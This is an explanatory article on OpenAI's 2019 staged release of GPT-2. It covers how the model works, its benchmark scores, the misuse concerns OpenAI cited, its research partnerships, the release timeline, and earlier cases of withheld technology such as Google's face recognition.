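# GPT-2's staged release: OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold a language model because of what it could do

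## What was GPT-2, and what could it do in February 2019?

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing possible misuse. It then released the model in four sizes over nine months. AI researchers were divided over the decision. Whether it made sense depends partly on how capable GPT-2 was. The program wrote more fluent prose than most people expected from a machine in 2019, but it was close to useless at most practical tasks.

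### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly speaking it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a fixed list of 50,257 of them.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

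A program that can estimate the factors on the right can also generate text by choosing a word, adding it to the text, computing new probabilities and repeating the process.

The model calculates these probabilities using a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Their values are arbitrary before training. During training, the developer runs text through the model, compares its predictions with the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that word slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the trained values, which researchers call weights, encode a lot about how people write. The weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission.

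Anyone who has the weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts so that it writes like them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, notes that this often takes less data and computing power than building a system from scratch. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that announced GPT-2, gives the example of a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which writes new reviews for a given star rating and product category.

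A model's weights give probabilities for the next word, and a separate rule chooses words from them. Always going for the most probable text works badly. When Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 search for highly probable continuations, it got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Drawing at random from the full list of words gave gibberish. Each unsuitable word has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they come up often enough to ruin a paragraph.

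The usual fix is to discard the unlikely words and draw at random from the rest. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into a", and the model assigns the (invented) probabilities in the first column below. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words, here three. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, here 80%. Both methods then scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%.

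| Next word | Model's probability | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 50% | 56% | 62.5% |
| mug | 30% | 33% | 37.5% |
| thermos | 10% | 11% | 0 |
| bowl | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| glass | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| all others together | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Top-k and nucleus sampling give similar results here. They differ when many words could plausibly come next, as after "My favorite thing in the world is". If a hundred words each have a probability of 0.9%, top-k with k = 3 discards ninety-seven good ones and makes the prose bland, while nucleus sampling keeps eighty-nine. Raising k to 40 helps with that sentence, but in the coffee sentence it allows dozens of words that make no sense.

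*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used top-k sampling with k = 10 to write stories, and OpenAI used it with k = 40 for the samples in the GPT-2 paper. Nucleus sampling appeared two months after the GPT-2 announcement. In tests on 5,000 passages from the second-largest GPT-2, Holtzman and colleagues found that top-k text was more predictable than human writing and that nucleus sampling came closest to the human level. The model's weights were the same under both methods, so February judgments of how well GPT-2 could write depended partly on the sampling method.

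### Size and training data

Little in GPT-2's design was new. It is a Transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and it closely follows OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, with a few technical adjustments. It can also use twice as much preceding text (1,024 tokens). The main change was scale. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT, and OpenAI trained it on more than ten times as much data.

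The data came from WebText, a collection OpenAI built. According to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, the researchers wanted text on as many subjects as possible, but the large public scrapes of the web contained a lot of unintelligible pages, and paying people to filter them would have cost too much. Instead, they collected every outbound link on Reddit that had earned at least 3 karma, a score that rises as other users vote for a post. They took this as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting or at least funny. This gave 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40GB of text, with nothing linked after December 2017. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it.

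OpenAI trained four models of this design. The February paper gave their sizes as 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters, but OpenAI had miscounted. By August 2019 it was using the corrected figures of 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1,558 million, so each model is known by two sizes. The name GPT-2 at first meant only the largest model, though people soon used it for all four.

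### Benchmark scores

Radford and colleagues tested the models "zero-shot", which means without any training on the task. They arranged the text so that the right continuation would be the answer. To get a summary, for instance, they pasted in a news article and added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which people on the web tend to follow with a summary.

GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets that test something close to plain word prediction, mostly beating systems built for those datasets. The test most relevant to writing at length is LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage chosen so that a person needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 got 63.24% right, compared with a previous best of 59.23% and more than 95% for people. Its margin over the previous record is less certain than it looks. GPT-2's raw score was 52.66%, and it rose to 63.24%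 only after the researchers filtered out common function words, because the model often predicted words that continued the sentence sensibly but could not end it. The previous record holder had worked under a different restriction, choosing only among words already in the passage.

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense with ambiguous sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 scored 70.70%, up from 63.7%, while people score above 92% and guessing gets about half right. The test has only 273 questions, so the improvement amounts to about 19 questions. GPT-2 came much closer to people on the Children's Book Test, in which the reader picks a missing word from ten options. It scored 93.3% on common nouns, where people reach 96%.

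Scores on LAMBADA rose with size, by less at each step:

| Parameters (corrected) | February 2019 label | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 117M | 12 | 45.99% |
| 355 million | 345M | 24 | 55.48% |
| 774 million | 762M | 36 | 60.12% |
| 1,558 million | 1542M | 48 | 63.24% |

Moving from the smallest model to the next raised the score by more than nine points, while the last doubling in size raised it by about three. On the common nouns of the Children's Book Test, the 774-million model scored slightly higher than the largest. By these measures, the full GPT-2 was only somewhat better than the next model down. But scores like these may not capture whether a page of invented news is coherent, which matters more for disinformation than filling in a missing noun in a children's book.

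GPT-2 performed poorly on tasks other than word prediction. It correctly answered 4.1% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, while systems that could look up information answered 30 to 50%. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, tried a hundred of the questions himself and got 17 right by his own count, or 14 under strict marking. GPT-2's summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from French scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system that had also learned without paired examples scored 33.5. Its makers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the data. It did best on reading comprehension, scoring 55 out of 100, where people score 89. Radford and colleagues called its zero-shot performance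 "far from use-able" in practice.

### The writing itself

GPT-2's prose caught the public's attention. In the most famous sample, a person wrote two sentences about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a full news story, with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, a description of the valley, and quotations from Pérez speculating about the animals' origins. The story stays on its subject and sounds like journalism throughout, but it gives the unicorns four horns each. The researchers picked it as the best of ten attempts and disclosed this in the paper's caption.

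OpenAI reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects that appear often in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, the output was reasonable about half the time, though this figure was OpenAI's impression and not a measured rate. On technical or obscure subjects, the output could be much worse. OpenAI also reported in the announcement that the model repeated itself, changed subject without warning, and sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

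The paper's unselected samples are a better guide to GPT-2's abilities than the unicorn story. Given the start of an encyclopedia-style passage on Muslim Spain, the smallest model dated the Spanish Empire to the ninth century BC. The full model's continuation reads like a real history book, but it has Saladin's capture of Jerusalem helping to drive the Muslims out of Spain. The larger model was much more convincing but, in this case, not much more accurate. OpenAI wrote in its documentation, quoted by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". That is a serious defect for most uses, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to produce fake news.

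GPT-2 did not mainly copy its training data, WebText. Radford and colleagues checked its output for eight-word runs that also occur in WebText, and found fewer matches than in comparable articles by people. In most samples, less than 1% of eight-word runs matched. An exception was the Gettysburg Address, which GPT-2 could recite and which occurs about forty times in the data.

GPT-2 was primitive compared with the models of 2026, which write working software and carry out long tasks on a computer. It could only continue a text, and its continuations often lost coherence.

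### What researchers normally published

Machine learning in 2019 had "very strong norms around openness", according to *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), a working paper from the Thoughtful Technology Project and the University of Cambridge. Researchers freely shared papers, code, data and trained models, mainly to spread the benefits of research widely and to let other scientists check results and build on them. When the publisher of *Nature* started a machine learning journal behind a paywall, there was a public backlash, which *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) cites as evidence of the norm's strength. Even *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report which argued that sharing everything by default gives tools to bad actors, acknowledged that the case for openness was well established.

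Releasing a model's code shows exactly what the researchers did, and releasing its weights lets others test the finished model without paying to train it again. Releasing the training data lets them look for flaws in the tests. If passages from a test also appear in the training text, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. Radford and colleagues looked for such overlap in WebText, GPT-2's training data, and found it small. Leaving out every affected LAMBADA question lowered the score only from 63.2% to 62.9%. But outsiders could not check this finding without access to WebText.

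Practice lagged behind the ideal. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), fewer than half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2018, the field's major conference two months before the GPT-2 announcement, came with code, which authors could choose whether to submit. The share reached 67% at ICML, another leading conference, in mid-2019, and 74.4% at NeurIPS that December. By then, the NeurIPS organizers said they expected code with papers introducing a new algorithm, but they still did not require it. Researchers surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) thought the field should encourage authors to share code, training data and trained models, but not oblige them to.

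OpenAI broke no rule in February 2019, and many papers that winter came with less material than the GPT-2 paper. But researchers did not usually explain such omissions by saying that the missing part was dangerous.

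## What did OpenAI hold back, and how was it released?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published the technical paper, the smallest of its four trained models and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code. Between May and November it released the larger models one at a time, and it gave somewhat different reasons at each step.

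| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Also published | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, sampling code, sample texts from the full model | Researchers could experiment with a small model while the larger ones stayed private because of possible misuse |
| May | 355 million | About two million outputs from all four models, part of WebText, a simple detector | Much less risk of misuse than with the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
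| August | 774 million | A report on the release, a template legal agreement for sharing models | Minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications, lessons from research partners |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | A stronger detector, an updated report | Hardly more convincing to readers than the 774-million model, no strong evidence of misuse, and a wish to complete a "test case" |

### The February decision

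Anyone with the weights could have run or fine-tuned the full model. A group with the dataset, the training code and enough computing power could have produced its own copy of the weights and checked OpenAI's results. Outsiders instead had a paper that described the design and how OpenAI had gathered its data, and they could try to rebuild the model from that at their own expense.

OpenAI's explanation was short. In the announcement, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and, further down, the danger that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four misuses:

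- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating the production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automating spam and phishing, which means messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money

OpenAI added that there might be other misuses it could not foresee. People already do all four of the listed ones by hand, so the worry was mainly about cost and volume. OpenAI argued that language models, together with earlier advances in fake images, audio and video, were making disinformation campaigns cheaper to run.

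OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a product tells the manufacturer and allows time for a repair before telling the public. Many people remember OpenAI as having called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but neither that phrase nor the word "dangerous" appears in the announcement. The popular version has some basis, since a developer that withholds a model for fear of misuse must think it could do some harm, but it overstates the confidence OpenAI expressed.

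Nearly a year before the announcement, OpenAI had predicted in its charter, a statement of its principles, that safety and security concerns would eventually lead it to publish less. It now suggested that GPT-2 might be an early example. Researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated when to publish work that others could misuse, and OpenAI thought AI researchers would need to have the same debate. It hoped GPT-2 would give them a case to discuss.

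OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work even if it withheld the model. It hoped that fewer organizations would be able to do so at first, and that the AI community would have more time to discuss the consequences. It also urged governments to monitor the spread and progress of AI more systematically and, in a footnote, invited politicians to consider penalties for misuse.

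In February, OpenAI set no date or conditions for releasing the larger models. It promised only to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months". In an early version of the notes accompanying its code, OpenAI wrote that it was "still considering release of the larger models".

### What OpenAI knew when it decided

The best account of how OpenAI reached the decision came four months later, on 13 June, when its policy director, Jack Clark, testified at a US House intelligence committee hearing on deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) and other manipulated media. According to *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019), OpenAI tested the model before the announcement by giving it prompts in various styles. A prompt that resembled news was more likely to yield something like a news article, and a fictional one could yield something like a children's story. This range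 made OpenAI increasingly concerned that people might use the model to write fake news, to imitate anyone who had written a lot online, or to produce what Clark called "troll-grade propaganda".

Clark described this concern as an intuition. He told the committee that OpenAI had not known how to "systematically generate evidence about the nature of this threat", or how to weigh the threat against the benefits of giving the model to other scientists. He cited no pre-release experiment on readers and no sign that anybody was planning to misuse such a model. His admission is probably accurate, because a company explaining its caution to Congress would normally want the threat to sound well established.

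OpenAI chose caution in response to this uncertainty, but Clark said it also wanted to start a conversation about publication norms and influence them by example. He called its release methods prototypes of "new norms", which OpenAI was trying to "evangelize" among AI researchers and policymakers. Both motives supported the same action in this case, but they won't always. A developer that mainly wants to set an example can do it with a fairly harmless model, and might even prefer one, because mistakes would do less harm.

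Clark argued that the spread of AI capabilities is hard to control, partly because developers tend to share their tools and partly because the techniques behind fake media have many legitimate uses. He suggested that the government pay for research on how other fields, such as gene editing and nuclear materials, anticipate misuse, and that it develop its own ability to measure what AI systems can do. He did not ask Congress to restrict the publication of AI research. Before the hearing, he had asked the AI community for suggestions and received 25 replies. A common view among them was that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive.

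### Release in stages

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had a more definite policy. In May it released the 355-million-parameter model and announced, in an update to the February post, that it would use "staged release", which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models. This would give people time to study each model, discuss its implications for society, and evaluate the effects of its release before the next one came out.

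Staged release relies on the smaller models being weaker versions of the larger ones. If people start using a small model for spam, the developer learns something about what they would do with a larger one and can still withhold it. The inference is imperfect, because someone who ignores a small model whose text is too unreliable may become interested in a larger, more reliable one. OpenAI itself thought that the full GPT-2 produced coherent text more easily than the 355-million-parameter version. Each release is also irreversible, since nobody can recall weights after others have downloaded them.

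OpenAI's February announcement contained no plan for a staged release, although the company's later descriptions suggest that it had one from the start. Solaiman and colleagues treat the February release as the first stage, and in November OpenAI referred to its "original staged release plan". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) says instead that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May, which fits the public record better. People at OpenAI may have expected further releases from the beginning, but the company had not committed to any.

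The May update also listed what OpenAI had considered in deciding to release the 355-million model:

- how easily various kinds of users could generate coherent text with models of different sizes
- what part people play in the process of generating text
- how likely others were to replicate and publish such a model, and how soon
- evidence of how people were using the released model, along with experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not observe
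- demonstrations of what was possible, such as the version of GPT-2 that wrote Amazon reviews
- how much demand there was for the models for beneficial purposes
- the opinions of experts and other interested parties

Several of these factors depend on people outside OpenAI. For instance, withholding a model achieves less once another laboratory has published a similar one. A model that was unsuitable for release in February could therefore be suitable in November, even if the model itself had not changed. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor or what finding would have been enough to stop a release, and it said it was still uncertain about some of the factors.

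OpenAI based its release of the 355-million-parameter model mainly on two judgments. It considered the risk of misuse higher than with the smallest model but "substantially lower" than with the full one, and it believed many others could already train a similarly capable system. It offered no measurement of either, though Clark gave the second judgment some support in June, when he told Congress that the May release had followed "continued evolution in the wider AI research field".

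OpenAI also published about two million text samples generated by all four models, including the two it was still withholding. According to OpenAI's notes on the collection, each model generated 250,000 samples by drawing from the full list of possible words and another 250,000 with top-k sampling at k = 40. For comparison, OpenAI included 250,000 human-written documents from WebText, roughly 3% of that dataset.

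The collection let outsiders look for biases in a sample of the full GPT-2's output or train a detector on it, and OpenAI supplied a simple detector as a starting point. But outsiders could not run the model, so they could not give it their own prompts, change the sampling method or fine-tune it. They would have learned little from random samples about how well it could imitate a particular newspaper or extremist group.

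### Sharing with selected researchers

Research of that kind required access to the model itself. In May, OpenAI said that it was sharing the two largest models privately with partners in AI and security, a policy it called "partnership-based sharing". In August it named four institutions, all American:

| Partner | Subject of research |
|---|---|
| Cornell University | How susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models |
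| Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its center on terrorism and extremism | How terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 |
| University of Oregon | Biases in GPT-2's output, using prompts designed to reveal them |
| University of Texas at Austin | Whether statistical methods can detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and whether they also work on other models |

A partner could receive the model under a legal agreement, use it through a secure interface that generated text on request, or both. An interface gives the developer more control because the partner can read the model's output but never holds the weights, and so cannot copy or share them.

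Solaiman and colleagues summarize the terms of the agreement in an appendix. Each partner received a free license to use the model for internal research on language processing, limited to its own list of approved uses. Partners could not give the model to anyone else or use it commercially, and they needed permission to publish any work derived from it. They had to update OpenAI on their research every four weeks and submit a written report at the end of the evaluation period, when the agreement expired. Either side could end the agreement sooner with 30 days' notice.

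The agreement also required research partners to send OpenAI any manuscript on their GPT-2 work at least 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, so that OpenAI could review it for safety. They then needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, so it had no right to block a paper for being embarrassing or critical.

This limit gave the researchers some protection, but the summary mentions no outside referee to decide what counted as a safety concern. This matters because the partners were there largely to study misuse. To judge a decision to withhold GPT-2, the public most needs detailed findings about how it could be misused, and those are also the findings that a developer can most plausibly call unsafe to publish.

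Under the partnership terms, OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited. OpenAI had reason to want careful partners, since a single leak of the weights would have ended the withholding, but a university's lawyers would have had reason to object to these terms. Solaiman and colleagues report that reaching agreement took extensive negotiation. They thank prospective partners "regardless of whether we ended up partnering", which suggests that some talks failed.

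They acknowledged other weaknesses in the system. Negotiating separately with every institution is slow, and they concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics researchers do with sensitive data. Each additional partner also makes a leak or a hack more likely, so a developer has to balance outside scrutiny against security. Private sharing can also be unfair to researchers who have little computing power and no connection to the laboratory. Having only four partners limited OpenAI's risk of leaks, but it meant that most people who wanted to test its claims about the full model could not.

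### The August release

OpenAI followed up in August, six months after the announcement, as it had promised. It released the 774-million-parameter model, a template of the legal agreement, and the first version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues.

In the accompanying post, OpenAI drew three lessons from the previous six months. The first was that laboratories could coordinate their releases, though with difficulty. Several groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a model as large as the full version. The second lesson was that people found GPT-2's text convincing, and the third was that detecting it automatically was hard, because a useful detector would need to be far more accurate than any that existed.

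These are strange reasons for releasing a larger model. If people believe the text and software cannot reliably detect it, that would seem to favor waiting, and OpenAI acknowledged that the research on persuasion made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In the report, Solaiman and colleagues supported releasing the 774-million-parameter model because they had found minimal evidence of misuse, though they warned that they could not see everything, and many beneficial uses. Programmers were using GPT-2 to complete code, Grammarly had shown that it could help correct grammar, and others had built games, chatbots and an experimental system for answering medical questions. The report also cites what OpenAI had learned from its partners and from discussions about publication norms. OpenAI had held one such discussion in March with the Partnership on AI, an organization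 of companies and research groups to which it belonged, and the two had begun a joint project on the subject in June.

OpenAI had said in May that it would share its "heuristics for release decisions" at this point. It described the evidence it had collected on misuse, detection and bias, but gave no rule for basing a release decision on that evidence. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and recommended that AI researchers develop "principled decision-making frameworks".

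In the August post, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model "in a few months", though a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change that. This reversed the position it took in February, when the full model was to stay private until OpenAI decided otherwise.

Clark defended the staged release in an interview with MIT Technology Review that month. He argued that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities, they will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. If none exist, he said, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". On this view, the staged release could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

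### The November release

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. Other developers had published larger language models since August, so it was no longer the most powerful text generator available to download. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process".

OpenAI also thought that releasing the full model would add little to the risk, because Cornell researchers had found that readers considered its text only marginally more credible than the 774-million-parameter model's. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It hoped that the weights would help researchers detect GPT-2's output, and it published a better detector of its own, although this could also help people evade detection.

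OpenAI released the full model even though Middlebury's researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and even though OpenAI thought its new detector was still too inaccurate to use alone. It did so partly because it no longer thought secrecy could do much. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in the updated report that "security through obscurity" had stopped being a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, and motivated people could replicate the rest. They expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skill. It was unlikely to stop a government or a sophisticated criminal group, which could train its own model.

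OpenAI believed the nine-month delay gave researchers time to work on ways of reducing misuse and gave the public time to learn to read with slightly more suspicion. OpenAI did not measure whether the public became more suspicious.

GPT-2's release was also an incomplete test of the staged approach, because OpenAI never found the kind of evidence it had said might change its plans. The release showed that a laboratory could release a family of models in stages when every stage went well, but not whether OpenAI would have stopped, or how much misuse it would have tolerated first.

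Even after November, OpenAI had not published everything it withheld in February. Solaiman and colleagues' timeline of the releases includes all four models but only a portion of WebText, and it does not include the training code. In February, OpenAI had said it was withholding the weights, data and code because of concerns about misuse. By November anyone could download and fine-tune the full model, so keeping the rest of the dataset private did little to prevent misuse of the model. OpenAI did not explain in its November post why it was still withholding the remaining data and the code.

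## Was capability really the reason, and was this the first such decision?

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because the quality of its writing worried people there, and partly because they wanted to practice holding something back before the stakes were high. At least one large company had kept a working AI system to itself for fear of misuse eight years earlier, although GPT-2 has a reputation as the first AI model withheld for what it could do.

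### Two reasons in one announcement

In its February announcement, OpenAI made two arguments for withholding the model. The first was that people might use it to deceive or abuse others. The second was that AI researchers would eventually face harder decisions about publication and should start preparing for them.

The second argument rests on the prediction in OpenAI's charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In the announcement, OpenAI described its work on GPT-2 as "potentially representing the early beginnings of such concerns", which is a much weaker claim than saying that this model was dangerous. It called the decision an experiment four times. Jack Clark followed the same line of thought in August 2019 when he said that the field would have to generate its own historical examples.

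Two researchers could agree that GPT-2 was harmless and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have withheld it. If it was harmless, withholding it to prevent misuse inconvenienced other researchers for nothing, but withholding it as a rehearsal could still be useful if later models needed such caution and people learned from the experience. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* treats the need for this kind of preparation as one of the real disagreements in the field. People who expect much more advanced and more harmful systems fairly soon have reason to develop careful norms now, "regardless of current harms", while people who doubt that such systems are coming see no need.

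The arguments also conflict over publicity. The same paper uses the term "attention hazard" for research that alerts malicious people to a possibility they had not considered. A developer that fears only misuse therefore has some reason to keep quiet, while one that wants a public rehearsal has to explain what it is holding back and why. OpenAI published a list of possible misuses next to some of the model's best writing. This doesn't show that its fear was insincere, since public concern may also push technology companies to build defenses. But the publicity makes more sense if OpenAI wanted a public rehearsal as well as to prevent misuse.

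### How the decision came about inside OpenAI

Clark's testimony to Congress gave OpenAI's own account of the decision. Toby Shevlane later obtained a franker account for his Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. He interviewed AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, including a senior member of OpenAI whom he calls Cameron.

According to Cameron, release decisions at OpenAI usually come from staff trying out what the organization has built. They did this with GPT-2 during 2018, while it was still in development, and began asking people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. The question confused most people, Cameron included, though the samples alarmed many of them. He remembers people telling him "don't release this before the midterms", the US elections of November 2018. Another interviewee at OpenAI mentioned the political background, especially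 misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

The worry grew as the model improved with training. Around December 2018 or January 2019, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May, Brexit and Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He was startled by how good the model had become. He posted samples for his colleagues and told them how many attempts each had taken, so they wouldn't think he had picked the best of a large batch. He thinks knowing this frightened them much more.

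Cameron also called withholding the model "a symbolic thing", a chance to take a stance and depart from the field's default. A colleague on the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, agreed that it was partly symbolic. Cameron reasoned that norms take years to change. If OpenAI did not start while caution seemed "like a big joke", researchers would not be ready in five years, when he expected caution to matter a lot.

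Google's research was another motive. At the end of January 2019, Google researchers posted about Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI took this to mean that Google would soon have a similar system and would not be cautious about releasing it. They wanted to speak first and frame the discussion, while withholding the model could still make a difference.

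Cameron was speaking in 2020, after a long public argument about the release, and may have remembered the process as more orderly than it was. His admission about symbolism is easier to trust than his memories of alarm, because it weakens the case that OpenAI was responding to an obvious danger. Shevlane concludes that GPT-2 posed a problem with no ready solution, and that the idea of cautious release already existed and needed a case to apply it to.

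People at OpenAI had certainly been thinking about limiting what they published for a while. A year before the announcement, Clark (2018) warned in issue #83 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, of what happens when "good people unwittingly release AI platforms that bad people can modify". That same month, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whose authors included OpenAI staff, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publication for security reasons. Shevlane found that OpenAI was then the only prominent AI laboratory publicly arguing for publishing less.

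Yet OpenAI released the original GPT model in 2018, the year it wrote the charter. If it had only wanted to set an example, it could have withheld that model. GPT-2 differed mainly in how well it wrote, so capability seems to have been necessary to the decision. It is much harder to say whether capability would have been enough without the wish to set an example.

### What "capability" meant in practice

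OpenAI wrote in the announcement that GPT-2's samples had "substantial policy implications" because language models were becoming easier to steer toward "scalable, customized, coherent text generation". A model that writes coherent text at scale makes it cheap to produce thousands of believable fake articles. The evidence for customization was a version of GPT-2 that wrote Amazon reviews. OpenAI presented it as a demonstration of control over the output, but such a program also has an obvious dishonest use in writing fake five-star reviews to order.

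The case therefore depended on reading the model's output, and OpenAI had picked the published samples by hand. It admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" but thought the samples were fairly representative.

The benchmark results were less clear. Many benchmarks measure perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.48. Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked that a drop of 0.8 had apparently made the model dangerous. On LAMBADA, which tests the use of longer context, perplexity fell much further, from 99 to 8.6. LAMBADA is probably the better guide to whether a model can write a coherent fake article. But Cameron's account suggests that the samples alarmed people at OpenAI, and he doesn't mention benchmark scores.

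A laboratory that withholds a model because of its capabilities has to identify an ability that is both risky and not already widely available, a difficulty Shevlane calls "the identification problem". Text generation met both conditions in early 2019, but other risky uses of GPT-2 did not. For example, a language model can also classify and search text, which would help a government monitor what people write. Google had already released BERT, which could do this about as well, so withholding GPT-2 on those grounds would have made little difference.

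OpenAI was therefore responding to what GPT-2 added to the tools people already had, not to all the harm someone might do with it. This is a sensible way to decide about a single model, but it can fail when progress comes in small steps, because each new model may add too little to justify withholding it even if the total increase over several years is dangerous. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* calls this the "slow drip problem".

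OpenAI also assumed that the risk of misuse rose with a model's size. This was reasonable within the GPT-2 family, but it works less well across different models. In May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, which came in sizes similar to GPT-2's but was trained on news articles. Shevlane judges that it was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news. Fine-tuning and better sampling methods can also make a model's output more convincing without making the model larger.

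### No threshold, no measurements, no condition

OpenAI had not written down in advance how capable a model would have to be for the company to withhold its weights. It could have decided, for example, to withhold any model whose invented news stories readers believed as often as real ones. Outsiders could then have argued about whether this was the right test and whether GPT-2 met it. AI companies later adopted written thresholds, but in February 2019 the decision depended on staff members' impressions.

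OpenAI had no measurements of misuse either. Cameron told Shevlane that in April, two months after the announcement, a colleague on the policy team "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out that OpenAI was nowhere near having enough research "to let us make good decisions". OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May. It had hinted at the problem in the announcement, where it said it wanted governments to monitor AI partly so that laboratories would have "a better evidence base" for decisions about publication.

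OpenAI also did not set a condition in February for releasing the larger models. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, published that July, says a developer can do this by naming a date, reassessing the risk at fixed intervals, waiting for an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technology, or releasing in stages. OpenAI eventually used a mixture of these.

This does not mean that capability was a pretext, since people can sincerely worry about something they have not measured. But without a threshold, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much weaker GPT-2 would have had to be to be released in full, or whether the company would apply the same standard to its next model.

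### Earlier systems that developers held back

The clearest earlier case is Google's face recognition technology. At a conference on 31 May 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group skeptical of Schmidt, reported his remarks in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* Schmidt said people could use face recognition in a very bad way as well as a very good one. He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

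Capability was central to this decision too, because a less accurate system would have threatened privacy less. Schmidt told a University of Minnesota audience that the system could take pictures of a room and identify the people in it, the Star Tribune reported. It had a 50% chance of recognizing someone from a front-on shot if at least 13 pictures of that person were online.

However, Google's fear of misuse is hard to separate from its fear of bad publicity. In CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces*, Hartmut Neven, whose image-recognition company Google had bought in 2006, said the work had often stalled because people at Google worried about how privacy advocates would react. He added that an established company had to be more conservative than a startup with nothing to lose.

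Google took a similar position again on 13 December 2018, two months before the GPT-2 announcement, as Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reported. In a post about its work in Asia, Google wrote that face recognition needed care to avoid "abuse and harmful outcomes". Its cloud division would not offer a general-purpose face recognition service to other companies' programmers until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Google explained its decision publicly and set a condition for release, but the condition was so loose that only Google could say when it had been met.

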